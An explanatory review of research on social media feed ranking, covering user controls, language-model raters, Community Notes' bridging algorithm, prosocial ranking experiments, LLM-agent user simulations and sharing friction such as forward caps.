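Muting a word or blocking an account filters out posts, whereas tapping "not interested" usually trains a model to give similar posts lower scores. These signals are rare but informative. According to a leaked Facebook analysis from 2022 that Cunningham and colleagues cite, people gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. When Facebook used the negative reactions to predict dislikes, "worth your time" answers improved by 3.3% and viral inflammatory posts fell by 8–10%.

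Few people change their settings, but that doesn't mean they are happy with them. According to an internal Meta document quoted in a lawsuit by Massachusetts, 0.72% of people hid like counts on posts when they had to opt in, while 35% kept them hidden when that was the default. Making a control easier to find can also increase its use, by as much as tenfold on one platform.

Since early 2026, companies have been trying to make feed controls easier to use by accepting ordinary language. In *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), Meta invites people to begin a public post with "Dear Algo" and say what they want more or less of. The National (2026) reported that YouTube was testing a similar chatbot. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that on 13 October Facebook introduced a chatbot prompt for adding and removing interests.

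It is less clear what happens when people's requests conflict with their behaviour. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, imagines someone who spends two weeks reading about a friend's possible illness. The friend turns out to be fine, but the feed keeps showing posts about the illness. Facebook combines written instructions with its existing signals, so the outcome depends on how much weight it gives the instructions.

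Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, write such a combination as

score = engagement score + w × (how well the post fits the request)

Suppose the illness video has an engagement score of 0.9 and a cooking video has 0.6, and the user has typed a request for no more videos about illness. If the illness video scores 0 for fit and the cooking video scores 1, the cooking video ranks first only when w is above 0.3. With w at 0.1, the illness video would stay at the top of the feed despite the request.

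Asking a language model to compare every request with every post would take far too much computing. Carroll and colleagues instead had a language model judge 220,000 examples, then trained smaller models to imitate its judgments. The smaller models turn requests and items into lists of numbers that a computer can compare almost instantly. In a study with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films, the system improved users' satisfaction and sense of control without reducing engagement. Films are an easier case than social media posts, which arrive constantly and sometimes come from people trying to trick the ranking.

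People also have to remember that a control exists. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested *Compass*, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, with 15 people over ten days. Everyone could write down what they wanted to see more of or avoid. For eight of them, Compass also showed short questions during relevant videos and steered the feed automatically, by simulating engagement with suitable videos and inserting some directly. The other seven had to open a separate page and start the process themselves.

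| | Compass | Separate page |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to existing preferences, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of videos that people had asked to see more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |

The seven people with the separate page made only one change in total, and one of them forgot the system existed. Low use of controls therefore seems partly due to where platforms put them. But Compass did not significantly reduce the share of videos people had asked to avoid. This matters for quality because quality signals are often used to demote content, but a test with so few participants could easily have missed an effect. Participants also asked mostly for particular topics, such as restaurants in New York, and seldom for a different pace or less compulsive viewing.

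### Language models as raters

A language model can apply a written standard to far more posts than paid raters could read, and the operator can change the standard by rewriting the instructions. Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to find hostile political posts on X. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the 19 values in Schwartz's theory, which Epstein and colleagues also used.

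GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored each post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expressed each value. Users gave every value a weight between −1 and 1, and the software ranked posts by the weighted sum of their scores. If someone gives caring a weight of 1 and power a weight of −0.5, a post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for power has a weighted sum of 4 − 1 = 3.

The researchers compared the model's scores with the average of at least four human raters. The model's average error was 0.95 points, while individual raters differed from the average of the others by 1.07. The model was therefore about as accurate as one extra human rater, though it did slightly worse on pleasure, novelty and achievement.

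In the first experiment, 141 people saw two versions of their own X feed and had to pick the one ranked by a value they considered important. They were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves. The effects were harder to see when people changed more weights. Those who changed one weight recognized their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed several.

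Recognizing a feed doesn't mean preferring it, and the experiments didn't test whether people would enjoy these feeds for longer than a few minutes. Among participants who could change all 19 weights, the new order had almost no correlation with X's (0.06 on average). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. That goes a little too far, because X's algorithm had already chosen every post in the experiment for that user's "For You" feed.

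### Who defines quality?

People disagree about who counts as an expert and which sources deserve trust, and Arcamona and colleagues doubt that human curators could settle fundamentally political disputes. Companies can publish their criteria, as YouTube does, so that people at least know which criteria they are disputing. They can also let viewers judge, or reward posts that people on opposing sides approve of.

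A company can still influence ranking through its choice of survey questions. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a more controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham says platforms do this because they want less controversial material but don't want people to see them removing it.

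The objection is much weaker for some signals than for others. Hardly anyone defends headlines that mislead readers about the article, and the best evidence that demotion helps is for clickbait. Scores for political bias or social value need a stronger justification, and users should be able to see and change them. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) presents MySky, a Bluesky feed that lets people do this. But most people never build or adjust a feed, so the company's default will still determine what they see.

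### Gaming the signals

Creators can adapt to a quality score as they do to engagement ranking. If a filter detects certain phrases, they can use new ones. Adapting is harmless when creators can raise their score only by making better posts, for example by writing headlines that match their articles. It becomes a problem when the score uses a proxy that creators can fake.

People can also game user controls by organizing to report or block an opponent. Cunningham and colleagues describe platforms that limit how much reports and blocks count, or give less weight to people whose past reports were unreliable. Random surveys are harder to manipulate because neither creators nor campaigners can choose who is surveyed.

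### Small communities and minority voices

Raters and software may misjudge posts written for people unlike themselves. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research in which members of minority groups quoted insults they had received to condemn them, and platforms treated the posts as hate speech. Language models may repeat such errors, and earlier studies found that their outputs favour Western and left-leaning views. If most raters miss what a post means to a small community, a model that makes the same mistake will look accurate when checked against the average rater.

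Companies can measure error rates separately for different languages and groups before giving a score much weight. They can also collect more survey answers where predictions are poor, since Cunningham and colleagues heard from several platforms that the same model worked better for some users and topics than for others. Predictions made for each viewer have an advantage over a single quality score, because a post in a minority language might get a low average rating but a high predicted rating from the people who can read it. Meta's trial on Reels, which increased niche videos, is encouraging, though Meta didn't report results for minority groups.

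### Do machine-generated posts defeat quality scores?

Generated posts are a problem partly because there can be so many of them. A filter that catches 95% of spam lets through 50 spam posts a day if 1,000 are submitted, and 1,000 if 20,000 are submitted. Generated text can also be fluent and well organized, so a rater or language model that rewards those qualities may score it highly even when it is false or empty.

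Signals that don't depend on style should remain more reliable. A platform can check whether an account copies its material, how often it posts and how people have reacted to it before. Surveys can show that polished posts bore people, but viewers may not notice that a convincing post is false.

Some viewers also object to AI-generated posts whatever their quality. Participants in the study by Barua and colleagues asked to avoid AI-generated videos as a category, alongside violent and low-quality ones. Other people enjoy these videos, so a single quality score would be wrong for one group or the other. Labelling generated posts and letting each user filter them would suit both groups, if platforms can identify the posts reliably.

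## Can a feed reward posts that appeal across divides?

A platform that ranks by quality has to decide whose judgement of quality counts. One option is to rank posts higher when people who usually disagree with each other approve of them. Researchers call this bridging-based ranking.

Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, compare two kinds of feed. In a feed ranked by engagement, a post does well with left-wing users if other left-wing users like it, whatever right-wing users think. A bridging feed puts posts that both groups like at the top and the most divisive posts at the bottom. Politicians and publishers who want attention would then have a reason to appeal to opponents as well as allies. Ovadya and Thorburn point to Polis, a consultation tool that has helped inform digital policy in Taiwan. Polis groups participants by how they vote on each other's comments, then shows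 how much support each comment has in every group.

### The model behind Community Notes

The best-known bridging system ranks fact-checks rather than posts. On X, volunteers write short notes to correct or explain misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful" (counted as 1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0). Until February 2022, when the programme was called Birdwatch, a note needed "helpful" ratings from at least 84% of its raters (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*). A large group of like-minded raters could therefore publish notes that everyone else thought were wrong.

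The replacement, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues describe in *Birdwatch* (2022), predicts how each person will rate each note:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the overall mean, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is this rater's leniency.
- iₙ is the note's general helpfulness.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, as positions on a line with zero in the middle.

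The software estimates all these numbers from the ratings, without any data on anyone's politics. People who rate the same notes similarly end up close together on the line. The product fᵤ × fₙ is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

Only iₙ counts towards publication. The overall mean is the same for every note, leniency is a trait of the rater, and the product measures how far a note pleases its own side. An ordinary recommender system uses such a product to find things that suit a particular user, whereas Community Notes estimates it so that it can be left out of the note's score. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that if raters split along the usual lines, the model gives the note a large fₙ and a small iₙ.

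A note originally needed a score of at least 0.40 to appear under a post. Notes at −0.08 or below count as unhelpful, and those in between need more ratings. *Auditing the Auditors* (March 2026) still gives 0.40, as do Bertani and colleagues in November, but X has added other conditions. According to *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026), the note's viewpoint must also lie within 0.5 of the middle, and variants of the model for particular topics and groups of users now contribute to the decision.

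### Eighty raters against twenty

Suppose 100 people rate two posts. Eighty are on side A, with a viewpoint of +1, and 20 are on side B, with a viewpoint of −1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the overall mean and everyone's leniency be zero.

Everyone on side A approves of a partisan post and nobody on side B does. To match these ratings, the model needs

iₙ + fₙ = 1 for side A

iₙ − fₙ = 0 for side B

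so iₙ and fₙ are both 0.5. People on both sides give the other post an average rating of 0.7, which makes iₙ 0.7 and fₙ zero.

| | Side A (80 people) | Side B (20 people) | Raw approval | General score (iₙ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan post | 1.0 | 0.0 | 80% | 0.5 |
| Post with shared appeal | 0.7 | 0.7 | 70% | 0.7 |

The partisan post wins on raw approval but loses on the general score. In this simple case, the general score is the average of the two sides' ratings, with each side counting equally. The partisan post would still score 0.5 if side A had 99 people and side B had one. (These scores can't be compared with X's threshold of 0.40, because X's model also subtracts the overall mean and each rater's leniency.)

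An average can still favour a post that only one side strongly likes. The partisan post, with an average of 0.5, would beat a post that both sides rated 0.4. X's limit on a note's viewpoint makes this less likely with notes.

If nobody from side B rates the post, the ratings alone can't show whether side A likes it because it is good or because it is partisan. X's software resolves this by penalising large scores when it fits the model. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of a note's general helpfulness score but only 0.03 times the square of its viewpoint score, so the software attributes approval to viewpoint whenever it can. With ratings from side A alone, the partisan post would get a general score of about 0.17 and a viewpoint score of about 0.83, and another thousand supporters from side A would barely change these scores.

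### Better agreement, fewer notes

Bertani and colleagues studied 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the months before and after the switch. Contributors' estimated viewpoints became less sharply divided into two camps, even among people active in both periods. Negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%, but they followed the division between the camps less closely. One possible reason is that new contributors must build a record of ratings that match the eventual outcome before they can write notes, and it is easier to spot a flaw and choose "not helpful" than to check a note's sources.

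The evidence that the notes themselves improved is weak. Ten outside evaluators judged 80 notes from each period, and the average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but in such a small sample the difference could easily be chance. The number of contributors was also growing at the time, so the new algorithm may not have caused all the other changes.

The new rule settled fewer notes than majority voting would have. Bertani and colleagues cite research in which only about 13% of posts with a proposed note ended up displaying one. Notes appeared an average of 26 hours after the post, while the half-life of reposting on X is about six hours. If reposting keeps halving at that rate, about 95% of reposts have happened by the time the note appears.

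Other platforms have nevertheless copied the approach. Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, describes a similar rule for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, under which people who have disagreed in the past must agree that a note is helpful. Meta publishes notes only in the United States so far and is testing the system in 16 Latin American countries. A note doesn't affect how widely Meta distributes the post.

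### From notes to posts

A feed has to rank a post within minutes, long before a balanced group of volunteers could rate it. Likes and replies could partly substitute for those ratings. CNetS, a research group at Indiana University, designed a ranking that promotes posts with positive reactions from a politically varied audience and demotes posts that attract toxic replies. Facebook has used approval from different groups as a signal for ranking comments.

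New posts have few reactions, so a platform may need to predict how people on each side would respond. It could use a language model to make this prediction, or promote posts with qualities such as curiosity and compassion in the hope that these appeal to both sides. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested both methods.

### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray, Budak and colleagues tested three of the competition's entries and two rankers of their own around the 2024 US presidential election. A browser extension altered participants' feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. The 9,386 participants each received one of the five rankers or, in the control group, the platform's normal order.

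| Ranker | What it did | Affective polarization (standard deviations) | Reported experience (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar material | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mostly with ones that contradict political stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
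| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with political posts that should interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level.

Like the "diversified extremity" feed on Bluesky, the two "Uprank" rankers used scores from Google's Perspective classifiers. They moved the typical item in a feed by about 30% of the length of the list.

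Diverse Approval is closest to the idea behind Community Notes, but its ratings came from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, rather than from voters. The model estimated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. Both estimates had to be at least 3, and the lower one became the post's score. This is stricter than averaging the two sides, and would give the partisan post in the earlier example zero instead of 0.5.

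Challenging Stereotypes looked for surprising news, such as Texas producing more solar energy than California. It also used posts where people would agree with the source but not the message, or the reverse. Add News chose outlets for their reliability and political balance, then matched their stories to topics the user had been reading about, so it isn't really a bridging algorithm.

### A small fall in hostility

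Across all five rankers, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The measure combined how warmly people felt towards each party and how comfortable they were having friends in it. The gap between people's feelings about the two parties averaged about 40 points on a 100-point warmth scale, and the rankers narrowed it by about 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues compare this to about two and a half years of the long-run rise in American polarization. But the warmth estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 0.1.

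Roughly half of the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. That still counts as depolarization, but people may not expect it when they hear that a feed has brought the two sides together. It also makes the result harder to compare with the 2.1-degree shift that Piccardi and colleagues found, which was only in feelings about the other party.

Two rankers, Add News and the version of Uprank Bridging that also demoted toxic posts, had significant effects individually. Neither effect would remain significant after a strict correction for testing five rankers at once, and the differences between rankers could be due to chance. Even so, it is disappointing that Diverse Approval had the smallest estimated effect on polarization. The researchers did not systematically check the language model's guesses against what Republicans and Democrats actually liked, so the result may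 reflect bad guesses rather than a problem with showing people posts that both parties like.

The effects on use differed by platform. The headline figures are a fall of 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook (about 7% of the time participants spent on the site in their desktop browsers), a fall of 0.2 minutes on Reddit (about 11%) and a rise of 0.32 minutes on X (about 11%). These figures may cover only the two Uprank rankers, because they are almost identical to the paper's separate results for those two combined. A simple average of all five rankers gives falls of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit, and a rise of only 0.13 on X. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute a day, or about 17%.

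Participants also reported slightly worse experiences when surveyed on whether they had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, or seen something that affected them badly or seemed bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the decline. In a post about the results, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team suggests that news about the other side may simply be "kind of a downer", and notes that they had little chance to test the rankers on users beforehand.

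The researchers found no change in well-being, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. People got no better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when the ranker had used up to 15% of their feed for news. Trust in other people rose slightly.

### What the experiment could not capture

The extension worked only in desktop browsers, but most people use social media mainly on their phones. Participants spent less than ten minutes a day on the altered sites, so many probably saw far more of their ordinary feeds than of the experimental ones. This is a good reason to expect a larger effect if a platform also changed its app.

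Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 kept it for at least a week and only 3,739 answered the final survey in January. People with altered feeds were no more likely to miss the surveys than the control group, so the comparison between the two is less likely to be biased. But the people who stayed may have been unusually patient or interested in politics, and others might have reacted differently.

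The experiment lasted six months, but by the final survey the Uprank rankers had run for only about four months and the others for about three. That was still much longer than the week in Piccardi's experiment, and long enough for some of the novelty to wear off.

Nobody wrote posts to suit the new rankings, because only a tiny share of readers had them. Stray and colleagues expect that if a whole platform adopted such a ranking, politicians and journalists would write more constructively and the effect would grow. Publishers did adapt to Facebook's 2018 change, though they moved towards outrage. Politicians and journalists might also disguise insults in compassionate language to get a better score from the classifier. The shift among Community Notes contributors is mildly encouraging, but politicians trying to win an election may respond differently from volunteers who want their notes published.

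Several members of the team are building GreenEarth, open-source software that will let people create and use feeds of this kind on Bluesky and related apps. The feeds will work on phones, but they will attract people who like the idea, so their users won't form a fair comparison group.

### A simulation with 500 artificial users

If writers and readers both respond to a new ranking, researchers without a platform's help can study the whole system only by simulating it. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated 500 users, each based on a real respondent to an American election survey. They used GPT-4o-mini to determine what each user would post and repost, and whom they would follow. Each feed contained five posts from accounts the user followed and five popular posts from other accounts.

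The artificial users soon formed partisan circles, and about 92% of the links between them joined users on the same side. A tenth of users had at least three-quarters of all followers, and the more partisan users had slightly more followers than the moderate ones.

Larooij and Törnberg then tried six remedies: a chronological feed, demoting popular posts, promoting posts from the other side, promoting posts with bridging qualities, hiding follower and repost counts, and hiding biographies. The chronological feed spread attention much more evenly but strengthened the correlation between extremity and influence. Promoting posts from the other side had almost no effect, because people kept engaging with their own side. Promoting bridging posts was the only remedy that substantially weakened the correlation between partisanship and popularity. It also raised the share of links that crossed party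 lines from about 8% to 13%, but concentrated attention on a few high-scoring posts.

They call these improvements modest and suggest that the problem lies in the basic structure of social media, where emotional reposts determine whom people discover and follow. The evidence for this plausible explanation is weaker than their summary suggests. They describe the basic version of the simulation as having no recommendation algorithm, but half of each feed consisted of popular posts from strangers, which stood in for algorithmic amplification. Under chronological order, partisan circles persisted but the extreme concentration of attention largely disappeared.

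They also treat the results as upper limits, because they applied each remedy in an extreme form. But the ranking remedies changed only the five posts from strangers, which made up half the feed. The bridging remedy promoted posts with qualities such as empathy and reasoning, much like Uprank Bridging in the human experiment. It didn't measure approval from both sides, so the simulation doesn't test the method behind Community Notes. The simulation also measured who followed and reposted whom, and a feed could make people less hostile without changing either.

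### Can language models stand in for people?

Simulations are useful only if artificial users respond to a change roughly as people would. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) checked this against a human experiment in which Yu and colleagues (2024) had nudged YouTube's recommendations towards news. Li's team created 13,835 artificial users, again with GPT-4o-mini, and gave each one 20 feeds of 40 real posts from X. In some feeds, two or four extra news posts replaced other material.

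| | Rise in news as a share of the feed (percentage points) | Rise in news as a share of activity (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on YouTube | 11.99 | 16.29 | 1.36 |
| Artificial users, two news posts | 4.93 | 6.55 | 1.33 |
| Artificial users, four news posts | 9.86 | 10.98 | 1.11 |

The ratios are close, but this isn't a demanding test. Users who clicked on posts at random would have a ratio of 1, since adding news to the feed would add the same share of news to their clicks. The human figure also counts videos watched, while the others count likes, comments, reposts and follows.

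Another result shows how a simulation can mislead. Moving two news posts to the top of the feed, instead of placing them at random, raised the share of activity involving news from 7.6% to 40.8%. People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, but the model received all 40 posts as one long text, and language models tend to give some parts of a long text more weight than others. In the unaltered feeds, 70% of the artificial users' activity involved the first three posts. Li and colleagues accept that this uneven weighting may have exaggerated the effect. They recommend using simulations to choose which ideas to test on people, not to replace those tests.

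This seems the right use for them at present. Both simulations relied mainly on a small model from 2024, and a current one might imitate people better. A good test would be to use artificial users to predict the result of a human experiment before it takes place, so that the model could not have learned the answer from published results.

### Does bridging reward blandness?

A post about a rescued dog is more likely to please both parties than a post about abortion. Critics therefore worry that bridging would fill feeds with pleasant trivia and push out arguments that people need to have.

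Data from Community Notes partly support this worry. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted its model to 212.9 million ratings and sorted some of the notes by topic. X had published 27.2% of the notes about scams but only 6.7% of those about immigration, where people disagree far more about what counts as misleading. A bridging system therefore corrects falsehoods most easily when they are politically uncontroversial. Andreou and Sirivianos also cite Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's finding that Community Notes does too little about polarizing posts around elections.

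A feed can avoid part of this problem by comparing posts only with others on similar subjects. Diverse Approval replaced political posts with other political posts and kept at least 15% of each feed political, so a post about a rescued dog could not take a political post's place. A platform could also add the bridging score to its value function with a moderate weight, so that a divisive post could still rank well if many people found it valuable.

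### Does it favour the middle?

Another objection is that bridging protects whatever moderates already believe. Campaigns that were once deeply unpopular, such as those for women's votes, might have scored badly for decades. Ovadya and Thorburn reply that bridging is meant to help people disagree with more understanding and respect, not to remove conflict or make everyone agree. Stray and colleagues describe a similar aim.

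How well this answers the objection depends on what the algorithm rewards. Uprank Bridging could favour a radical argument if the writer made it thoughtfully, but a system that requires approval from both sides would probably rank the same argument low, however politely the writer put it. Some design choices in the challenge do favour the centre. Challenging Stereotypes excluded strongly partisan posts and limited pessimistic ones, and Diverse Approval drew largely on established news outlets, civil society groups and elected politicians. The experiment measured hostility between the parties, so it doesn't show whether people's policy views also moved towards the middle.

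Agreement between two large groups can also come at a third group's expense. If Republicans and Democrats both gave 0.7 to a post mocking a small religious minority, it would score 0.7, the same as the post with shared appeal in the earlier example. A separate penalty for insults would help when the mockery was obvious.

The same problem arises when people are divided by something other than left-right politics. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that X's basic model places everyone on a single line to avoid finding false patterns in sparse data. Andreou and Sirivianos found that adding a second line made predictions of ratings noticeably better, while a third added little. They interpret the second line as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. It matters most for notes about Covid and the war in Ukraine.

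They then looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right. X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse, and adding the second line to the model would not have got them published, because their general scores were low with or without it. But with a single line, the model can't distinguish a note that nobody much likes from one that people who trust institutions find helpful and others reject.

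X could require agreement across both divides, which would leave even more false posts uncorrected, or accept agreement across either, which would publish notes that one camp strongly disputes. Andreou and Sirivianos do not choose between these options.

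## Does slowing down sharing help?

Community Notes usually appear too late to prevent most reposts of a misleading post. Friction on sharing can work sooner because nobody has to decide first whether a post is true. The platform adds a small extra step, delay or limit, such as a question before a repost goes through or a cap on how many people can receive a forwarded message. This affects how far a post spreads, whereas delays on opening an app or scrolling affect how long one person stays.

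### How a small change can end a chain

Suppose everyone who shares a post reaches 50 people, and 2.4% of them share it in turn. Each share then leads to 50 × 0.024 = 1.2 more, and the chain can grow without limit. After 20 rounds, an average of 225 people have shared the post.

Now suppose that a prompt puts off a quarter of the people who would have reshared it. Resharing falls to 1.8%, each share leads to only 0.9 more, and the average chain ends after

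1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 sharers

Epidemics work the same way, and shrink once each patient infects fewer than one other person.

The effect is this large only because 1.2 and 0.9 are on opposite sides of one. If each share led to 2 more, cutting resharing by a quarter would lower that to 1.5, and the chain would still grow. If each share led to 0.4 more, the average chain would shrink only from 1.7 sharers to 1.4. Friction therefore most affects posts that would only just have gone viral. Even at 1.2, about two chains in three die out early by chance.

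Real chains of sharing also run out of new people to reach. X and TikTok also show posts to strangers without anyone having shared them, and making the share button slower to use can't directly stop that.

### Do false stories depend more on long chains?

A prompt that deters a quarter of all resharers slows an accurate flood warning as much as a hoax. If true and false posts spread equally well, both lose the same proportion of their audience, and people see fewer shared posts of the same average quality. Quality improves only if the prompt deters a larger proportion of people from resharing false posts than true ones, or if false posts depend more on long chains of reshares.

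*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that false claims spread further than true ones. The researchers traced about 126,000 chains of retweets, from 2006 to 2017, of claims that fact-checkers had investigated. True claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false chains routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. No true claim went beyond ten retweets in a row, but some false ones reached 19. People who spread false claims had fewer followers, so large audiences don't explain the difference. After adjusting for the original poster's followers, activity and similar traits, the researchers estimated that false claims were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones.

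An example with invented starting figures shows what such a gap would mean for friction. In it, each share of a false story leads to 70% more new shares than each share of a true one.

| | True story | False story |
|---|---|---|
| New shares per share | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Average number of sharers | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| Average number of sharers if resharing falls by a quarter | 1.6 | 2.8 |

The friction treats both stories alike, but the false one loses 59% of its sharers and the true one only 20%.

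In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) challenged part of the 2018 finding. When they compared true and false chains of the same size, most of the differences in shape disappeared. They concluded that false news spreads in much the same way as true news, and differs mainly in being more infectious. This doesn't weaken the argument for friction, since the false story in the table has longer chains only because it is more infectious. But it counts against the idea that a platform could recognise a falsehood by the shape of its spread.

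A later analysis, *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022), examined individual retweets instead of whole chains. Even with chain size held fixed, false rumours attracted more retweets than true ones, and the gap widened further down the chain. If this finding holds, limiting chain length would affect falsehoods more than we would expect from chain size alone.

All of this work depends on knowing who passed a post to whom, but Twitter's data credit every retweet to the original poster. Researchers have to infer the path, and errors become more likely as chains get longer, according to *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024). Fact-checkers also choose which claims to investigate, so the true claims in the 2018 data may not resemble ordinary news. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*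 reports that false stories do not have an advantage on every platform. It is therefore reasonable to assume that advantage for rumours on the old Twitter, but a platform would need to check it before relying on it.

### Why messages get less reliable as they travel

Messages can also become false as people pass them on. One tweet invited people to a "street style shooting" in London's Oxford Circus for an advertisement. Within minutes, people were warning each other about gunfire. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2018) retell this case in *Learning through the Grapevine* and use a mathematical model to study how a platform could limit such errors without reading anyone's messages.

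In the model, a message says one of two things, for example that a vaccine is safe or that it is dangerous. Each person who receives it passes it on with probability *p*. Those who pass it on sometimes reverse it, by accident or on purpose. Let *a* be the probability that "safe" becomes "dangerous" and *b* the probability of the opposite change. If the vaccine really is safe, the share of surviving messages that still say so after *t* steps is

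(b + a × Mᵗ) / (a + b), where M = 1 − a − b

Jackson and his co-authors give an example in which the two probabilities are 10% and 3%. If the more common error turns "safe" into "dangerous", messages become less accurate as follows.

| Steps from the source | Correct messages if the vaccine is safe | Correct messages if it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 67% | 90% |
| 8 | 48% | 84% |
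| 20 | 28% | 78% |

If the vaccine is safe, most messages are wrong once they have travelled more than about 7.5 steps. A platform that stopped messages after seven steps would keep true ones in the majority whether or not the vaccine is safe. If both kinds of error were equally common, no limit would be needed, because true messages would always slightly outnumber false ones.

Someone at the end of a long chain can't correct for these errors by listening to more people. After 20 steps, 72% of messages say "dangerous" if the vaccine is safe and 78% if it is dangerous. But if people exaggerate 13% of the time instead of 10%, about 79% of messages say "dangerous" even when the vaccine is safe. A listener who doesn't know exactly how often people exaggerate therefore can't tell whether the vaccine is safe. In *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (2026), Jackson, Malladi and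 McAdams prove more generally that with even slight uncertainty about the error rates, what a perfectly rational listener can learn shrinks to nothing as chains lengthen, however many independent sources there are.

### Capping forwards, or removing the share button

A limit on depth requires the platform to count how many times people have passed a message on. Where that is impossible, Jackson and colleagues suggest limiting breadth, the number of people to whom each user can forward it. With fewer forwards at every step, a larger share of the messages that reach someone come from nearby. On average, true messages outnumber false ones if each person can forward to fewer than

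(1 − 2a) / (p × M)

people, where *a* is the larger error rate. If people pass on a fifth of what they receive, the limit in the example is 4.6.

WhatsApp chose a cap of five after critics blamed the app for rumours that led to mob killings in India and for misinformation around Brazil's 2018 elections. The similarity to 4.6 is a coincidence. If people passed on half of what they received, the formula would give a limit of 1.8.

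A cap like WhatsApp's can work even though it never affects most users. Suppose 100 people receive a message. Nine of them forward it to five people each, and two forward it to 50 each. That makes 145 deliveries, or 1.45 for each person who received the message. With a cap of five, the same eleven people make 55 deliveries, or 0.55 each, and the chain dies out.

The limit is weaker in practice. Users can send the message again to another five contacts, though this is tedious, and a group chat counts as one recipient however many members it has. The cap's effect is also hard to judge. Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2023), in *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media*, list it among many platform measures and complain that companies disclose too little about how they tested and introduced these measures.

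Another proposal is to remove the share button after a post has been reshared a set number of times in a row. Anyone who wanted to pass it on would then have to copy it into a new post. If the button disappeared after two reshares, the false story in the earlier example would fall from an average of 6.7 sharers to 2.6, and the true one only from 2 to 1.75. This is slightly better than cutting all resharing by a quarter, because it leaves short chains alone. But a copied post starts a new chain with its count at zero, so a determined group could keep a story spreading indefinitely. The limit would also stop an urgent, accurate warning at the same point as a hoax.

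The theory of drifting messages is a weaker argument for this proposal than it first appears. A share button makes exact copies, so sharing a post doesn't make it less accurate. Messages change when people retell them in their own words, and taking away the button might encourage more retelling.

### Asking people to read first

Facebook and Twitter have both shown prompts encouraging people to open an article before sharing it. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024), an analysis of more than 35 million public Facebook posts from 2017 to 2020, found that people shared about 75% of forwarded links without clicking on them. They did so more often with politically extreme articles and with articles that matched their own politics.

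This friction is somewhat selective, since it need not bother anyone who has already opened the link. It works best against articles with misleading headlines, but someone who reads a false article to the end may believe it and share it with more conviction. It also applies less often than it once did, because few of the posts people see on Facebook now link to outside sources.

Twitter went further and tried requiring people to write a comment before sharing a post. Jahn and colleagues say the test had limited success.

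### Reminding people about accuracy

Most people say they want to share only accurate news, but they may not be thinking about accuracy when they share something on social media. An accuracy prompt is a brief reminder to consider it, such as a question about whether a headline is true. In survey experiments, these prompts typically reduce people's stated willingness to share false claims by 9–10%.

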